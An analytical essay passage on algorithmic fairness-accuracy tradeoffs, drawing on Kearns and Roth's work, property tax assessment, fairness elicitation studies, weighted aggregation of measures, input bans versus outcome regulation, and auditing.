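With enough data, new inputs can only improve the frontier or leave it unchanged. The original models may also have fallen well short of the best their own inputs allowed, and any such model can be improved on both measures at once. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tradeoffs may be more common where officials already operate close to the frontier.

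Accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness in property tax either. Owners of expensive homes are more likely to appeal their assessments. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. A successful appeal can correct an error, but if most corrections go to expensive homes, the tax becomes both more accurate and more regressive.

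The study undermines the assumption that officials must accept a less accurate system to get a fairer one. Whether they must depends on where they start, and many counties start far from the frontier. This would probably not surprise Kearns, who told Akst that people who ignore the tradeoff may do worse on both accuracy and fairness than they need to.

### Where the cost goes

Kearns has answered the objection that better data or separate models make the tradeoff unnecessary. In Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), a podcast interview, he discusses a face recognition system trained on photographs, 75% of which show white people. Its developers could collect more photographs of Black people or train a second model. Either might remove the disparity without losing accuracy, but both would take time and money. In another 2019 interview, transcribed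 in Swell AI's *Algorithmic Fairness, Bias, Privacy, and Ethics in Machine Learning*, he calls the objection valid but replies that a developer who avoids the loss of accuracy may just have to give up something else instead.

This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim from "fairness reduces accuracy" to "fairness costs something", and the cost may be tiny. Census data are free, and Smith and colleagues expect that counties could add them at little or no cost. Some counties would have more to do, since only 16% of the assessment offices in a 2019 survey used automated valuation models, and about a fifth of respondents mentioned problems such as tight budgets or a lack of technical expertise. A company that had to collect thousands of medical records from a rare group might have to pay much more.

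### When the records are wrong

Money can't always solve the problem, because both axes of the frontier depend on recorded outcomes. Kearns concedes in the Swell AI transcript that if racist police officers decide whom to stop and frisk, no clever algorithm can undo the damage downstream.

An invented example shows how badly a frontier can mislead. Two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 offenders, but police arrest 160 of the offenders in group A and only 80 in group B. A model that flags all 400 offenders and no one else will appear to make 160 mistakes, because offenders who were never arrested count as innocent in the records. Its measured error rate is 8%. Its measured false positive rate is 5% in group A and 13% in group B, so it also appears unfair to group B.

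A model that predicts the arrests perfectly appears to have no error and no unfairness. On the computed frontier it dominates the model that is right about everyone, even though the arrest model misses 160 offenders and flags twice as many people in group A as in group B. Limiting the gap in false positive rates wouldn't help, since the arrest model already satisfies any such limit.

Property records have a milder version of this problem. Smith and colleagues judge assessments against sale prices, but they cite research finding that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods as much as 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that moving assessments closer to sale prices would still help, because owners in those neighbourhoods pay too much tax even relative to the depressed prices.

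Biased predictions can also produce more biased records. Kearns described to the Carnegie Council interviewer how police using a model trained on arrests send more officers to the places where they have made the most arrests. The officers then make more arrests there, which seems to confirm the prediction. He thinks the remedy for racism in a police force has to come from better policies, oversight and education.

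## Who chooses the point on the frontier

Kearns thinks computer scientists should compute the frontier and leave the choice of a point to policymakers, regulators and other people with a stake in the decision. In his Carnegie Council talk, he said the right balance might differ between criminal risk assessment and Google's advertisements for science and engineering jobs. He said on the Artificial Intelligence podcast that the curve may have to become the interface between researchers and decision-makers. A researcher would show a court system how much accuracy it would give up for each reduction in racial disparity, and the court system would choose a point on the curve.

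At the Brookings event, Roth gave an example from privacy. The US Census Bureau was preparing to add random noise to its 2020 statistics so that nobody could work out an individual's answers. More noise protects people better but makes the figures less reliable for distributing federal money. Roth described a committee that would have to choose the amount of noise by looking at plots of this tradeoff.

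Kearns says little about who decides when stakeholders disagree. Often it will be the model's owner. At the same event he said that Google would lose revenue if it removed racial bias from how it chooses who sees ads for high-paying jobs, and that the company has to decide whether it wants to do so.

Kearns and Roth argue that a decision-maker who ignores the tradeoff still ends up at some point on the chart. If the college in the invented admissions example set its cutoff at 1300 to gain a reputation for high standards, it would have picked a dominated model. We couldn't infer from this choice how much the college values fairness, since it may never have seen the alternatives. The 1300 cutoff is also dominated only under one definition of unfairness.

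### Decisions that come before any curve

Suppose the college measures unfairness by the gap between the groups' admission rates instead of their false rejection rates. The applicants, cutoffs and mistakes stay the same:

| Shared cutoff | Error | Gap in false rejection rates | On that frontier? | Gap in admission rates | On that frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 45.5% | 0 | Yes | 50 | No |
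| 1100 | 25.0% | 50 | Yes | 50 | No |
| 1200 | 4.5% | 100 | Yes | 50 | Yes |
| 1300 | 27.3% | 50 | No | 25 | Yes |

The cutoff of 1300 is now the fairest of the four, and 1200 dominates both cutoffs that helped qualified minority applicants. So whoever picks the definition removes some options before anyone else sees the chart. Kearns said at Brookings that this choice lies "firmly in the human domain" and is in some ways harder than the science.

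The choices of whom to protect and what counts as harm are just as open to dispute. Kearns pointed out on the podcast that a false rejection isn't the only possible harm in lending, because a loan can also harm a borrower who can't repay it. Critics ask him why a definition of fair sentencing considers defendants but not the victims of crime. Others ask why a particular racial group should be protected at all, which draws him into old arguments about affirmative action. Before any of this, society has to decide whether an algorithm should make the decision. Kearns told the Carnegie Council audience that he would be extremely wary of autonomous weapons even if they never missed, because only a human can accept moral responsibility for killing someone.

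In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object that setting accuracy against fairness is itself a value judgement. Researchers talk about the "cost of fairness" when they could just as reasonably talk about the cost of accuracy, and this puts the burden of justification on whoever wants a fairer model. The chart can be read in either direction, and Kearns asks people to consider both. But the "price of fairness", a ratio he and his co-authors defined, uses the most accurate model as its baseline, so the criticism applies to some of his work.

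Cooper and Abrams also argue that equality is a poor substitute for fairness when a group needs extra help to make up for past discrimination. Kearns can reply that his method works with any precise definition of fairness, although most of his experiments measure gaps between groups.

Their other complaint about accuracy is that researchers often measure it against records shaped by past unfairness. Kearns and Roth largely accept this. Roth's example at Brookings was a health product that was supposed to predict patients' health but predicted their future medical costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the model was biased against them. Predicting health itself could have improved accuracy and fairness together.

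Cooper and Abrams's objection to collecting more data is harder for Kearns to answer. More data about a disadvantaged group may make a model fairer, but it also means more surveillance of people the authorities often already watch closely. When Kearns discusses what extra data requires, he mostly counts the developer's time and money. He did tell the Carnegie Council audience that more fairness might mean less privacy. Cooper and Abrams suggest treating surveillance as a constraint, which would fit Kearns's method quite well, since a lender could look for the best models that stay within a limit on what it collects.

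### Asking people what they consider fair

Kearns admits that researchers like him invented nearly all the definitions of fairness in use and know little about what other people consider fair. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) studied people's views of fairness without asking them to define it. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and charge severity, but not whether the person had reoffended. For each pair, they said whether a model should treat the two people equally. The researchers gave no guidance about fairness, so a student could ignore race, or discount the records of Black defendants on the grounds that police watch them more closely.

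Jung and colleagues turned each student's answers into a separate fairness constraint. For every pair the student wanted treated equally, the model's predicted probabilities of reoffending could differ by at most γ. The algorithm searched for the lowest error at each value of γ, from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no restriction), which gave each student a Pareto curve.

The curves varied widely from student to student. Without constraints, the error was about 32%, and at worst the constraints raised it to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. For some students, the model could become much fairer with only a slight increase in error. For others, the curve was almost a straight line, the worst possible shape. Using the best model some of the time and random predictions the rest of the time gives a straight line, so for these students the algorithm found hardly anything better than such a mix.

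Students who restricted more pairs tended to get less accurate models, with a correlation of about 0.69. The choice of pairs also mattered, since error at γ = 0.3 varied by nearly 8 percentage points among students with about 16 constraints.

Together the students supplied 1,432 constraints, and enforcing all of them also produced the worst possible curve. When Jung and colleagues let the algorithm break some constraints, it could match the unconstrained error with an average violation of about 25%. They infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. The algorithm breaks whichever constraints interfere most with accuracy, so this apparently easier compromise may sacrifice the ones some students cared about most.

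The participants were undergraduates, not defendants or judges, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change COMPAS. They also measured the curves on the same records they used for training. The experiment is better evidence that people disagree than it is of what any affected community wants.

Jung and colleagues varied γ themselves, and *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) also asked people about it. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs of defendants from their own racial group, deciding whether the difference between two scores was acceptable for people in similar situations. This produced 12,000 answers about how much inequality people will tolerate. However, a court can't use comparisons within one racial group to determine what gap between groups would be acceptable.

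### Combining the measures

If people care about several kinds of fairness and accuracy, someone has to combine them. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that the combination should be a weighted sum:

overall value = α + Σ w_M × u_M

Here u_M is how good a model's result on measure M is, w_M is the weight on that measure, and α is a constant. Kinney imagines one person for each measure, who cares only about that measure. He argues that if all of these people are indifferent between two gambles over a model's results, the gambles should count as equally good overall. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that the overall value must be a weighted sum.

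The terms in the sum measure how good or bad the results are, which need not be proportional to the raw measurements. Suppose the college, again comparing false rejection rates, thinks a 100-point gap is four times as bad as a 50-point gap. It could square the gap, divide by 100, give the result a weight of 0.5 and add the error. The totals are 45.5 for a cutoff of 1000, 37.5 for 1100 and 54.5 for 1200, so the college should choose 1100. If the penalty were proportional to the gap, no weight would make 1100 the only best choice.

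Kinney's condition about gambles is controversial. Suppose one coin toss decides between a model that does well on both accuracy and fairness and one that does badly on both, while a second decides between an accurate but unfair model and a fair but inaccurate one. Someone who cares only about accuracy, or only about fairness, has an even chance of a good result in either toss, so the condition requires indifference between the two. But a cautious court might prefer the second toss because it avoids any risk of the model that fails on both. Kinney allows extra terms for such combinations.

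Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve object to conditions of this kind because two gambles can look equally good to everyone beforehand even though only one risks leaving somebody very badly off. Kinney replies that this risk matters for real people, but the single-minded people in his argument are imaginary. His reply seems weaker for a measure such as a group's false rejection rate, which counts real applicants.

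Even if the sum is right, the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Kinney leaves them, and the shape of each u_M, to moral and political debate. In practice, researchers can easily end up choosing them. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) demonstrates a weighted system on COMPAS and healthcare data. It gives each hypothetical stakeholder one preferred fairness measure, based on the researchers' reading of the literature, then picks the weights that do best on that measure while keeping accuracy within 5 percentage points of a model with no fairness penalty. The researchers acknowledge that the preferences are hypothetical, but the 5-point limit is also a value judgement.

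### Limiting outcomes instead of inputs

Once society has chosen a point, it needs a way to make companies respect it. American law often does this by forbidding certain inputs, such as race in lending models. Kearns told the Carnegie Council audience that these laws are a bad idea. A ban forces a single rule onto groups that differ, and it does little to hide race, because a postcode, a type of car or even a choice of computer can be a clue to it. He would regulate results instead: "Use any data that you want. Don't racially discriminate."

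*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proves when Kearns is right about banning inputs, using a model with two groups. A regulator controls the inputs, and someone else, such as a hospital, uses them to make the most accurate predictions it can. The regulator may ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. The model defines unfairness as the gap between the groups' errors.

If the permitted inputs are "group-balanced", banning group identity makes things worse for every regulator who wants lower errors and a smaller gap, however they weigh the two. Inputs are group-balanced when each group's best model makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. This is true of the invented college data, where the majority's best cutoff misclassifies none of the majority and half of the minority, and the minority's best cutoff does the reverse. If the inputs aren't balanced, perhaps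 because one group's medical records are much poorer, some regulators may lose nothing from the ban.

Bans on other inputs can also backfire. Suppose two groups of equal size, Red and Blue, each have a 50% rate of some illness, and the only available test is always right for Red patients but right only 60% of the time for Blue ones. The hospital is wrong about half of each group without the test, and about no Red patients and 40% of Blue ones with it. A regulator who cares only about the gap would ban the test, which leaves both groups worse off. If the regulator can use group identity, it can instead add noise to the Red results until the hospital is wrong about 40% of each group. This is still an unattractive way to treat Red patients, but both groups get fewer errors than under the ban. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that once group identity is available, banning any other input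 that would change some decisions in both groups is worse for all these regulators.

The theorems only partly support Kearns. They compare a ban with the best possible use of the information, but giving race to a company that cares only about accuracy could widen the gap. His proposal avoids that problem by also limiting the outcomes. The regulators in the theorems judge a policy only by its error rates. Neither the proofs nor Kearns's examples address the view that it is wrong in itself for a lender to consider race.

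### Checking the results

Enforcing a rule about outcomes requires someone to measure them. In their Brookings policy paper, Kearns and Roth argue that regulators should audit models continually instead of waiting for a scandal. They point out that journalists, not the Federal Trade Commission, uncovered the privacy violations that led to the agency's $5 billion fine against Facebook. An auditor could work without a company's code by submitting cases to the model, recording the answers and comparing averages across groups.

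Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets. Kearns and Roth reply that only regulators would have access, and only for regulatory purposes. Financial regulators already see trading data detailed enough to reveal the strategies of secretive hedge funds. A bigger obstacle may be that few people at the agencies have training in machine learning. Companies also have reasons not to audit themselves. Roth said at the Brookings event that, according to New York regulators, many lenders could check whether they give women lower credit limits but don't, because the results could be used against them in court.

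Audits would also have limits. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor can't calculate a false rejection rate from the model's answers alone. A disparity may also have causes outside the model. Kearns and Roth cite a study that found Google showed ads for science and engineering jobs to men more often than to women, partly because advertisers pay more for women's clicks. Kearns and Roth still think audits are worth doing, because finding a disparity is the first step towards understanding it.

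In Hendrix's interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), Ben Green, who studies information and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that algorithms should be judged by what happens when people use them rather than by their accuracy and fairness scores. As a new graduate, he helped build a system to tell the city of Memphis which run-down properties needed investment. Its website soon stopped working because the city had no staff to maintain it, and there was no money to act on the predictions anyway. In later research, he found that a system can do well on the usual measures and still fail because its users misunderstand it or don't want the information.

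Judges can treat groups unequally even when a risk score has the same error rates for each, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing a point on Kearns's frontier. Suppose a risk score has a false positive rate of 20% in two groups, and judges detain only people it flags. If they follow the flag 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, they will wrongly detain 18% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 12% of the second's.

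Kearns accepts much of this. He said in the 2024 Penn Engineering interview that a risk score's designer may be unable to fix how the legal system uses it. At Brookings he said his work deals with the middle of a process that starts and ends in the world, and that some of the hardest problems are at either end. He also suggested that a neighbourhood may be a poor lending risk because banks have refused to lend there for years. More loans might eventually make its residents better borrowers, and a model could in principle account for this, but he said researchers had done very little work on it. His best defence is that engineers can improve a model now, while courts and banks change slowly. That is a good reason to remove avoidable disparities from a model, but it doesn't show that the model with the better scores will do more good.

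### When nobody agrees what "good" means

The frontier also requires a measure of performance, which is often missing for generative models, which produce text and images. In the Penn Engineering interview, published in April 2024, Roth said that computer scientists working on these models often lack a clear definition of what they want from them. Kearns gave the example of ChatGPT, which is trained with a precise objective, predicting the next word, but people don't use it for that purpose.

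Kearns expected the science to become useful again once people divided language models into specific uses. He would tolerate no toxic language from a model that writes bedtime stories, but probably a good deal more from one that helps with literary fiction. In the meantime, companies were relying on "guardrail" models, which monitor a conversation and intervene when they detect something toxic. Kearns called this a step backward scientifically. Roth said researchers did not yet have a firm understanding of how to train a model that predicts words well and doesn't produce toxic or biased text in the first place.
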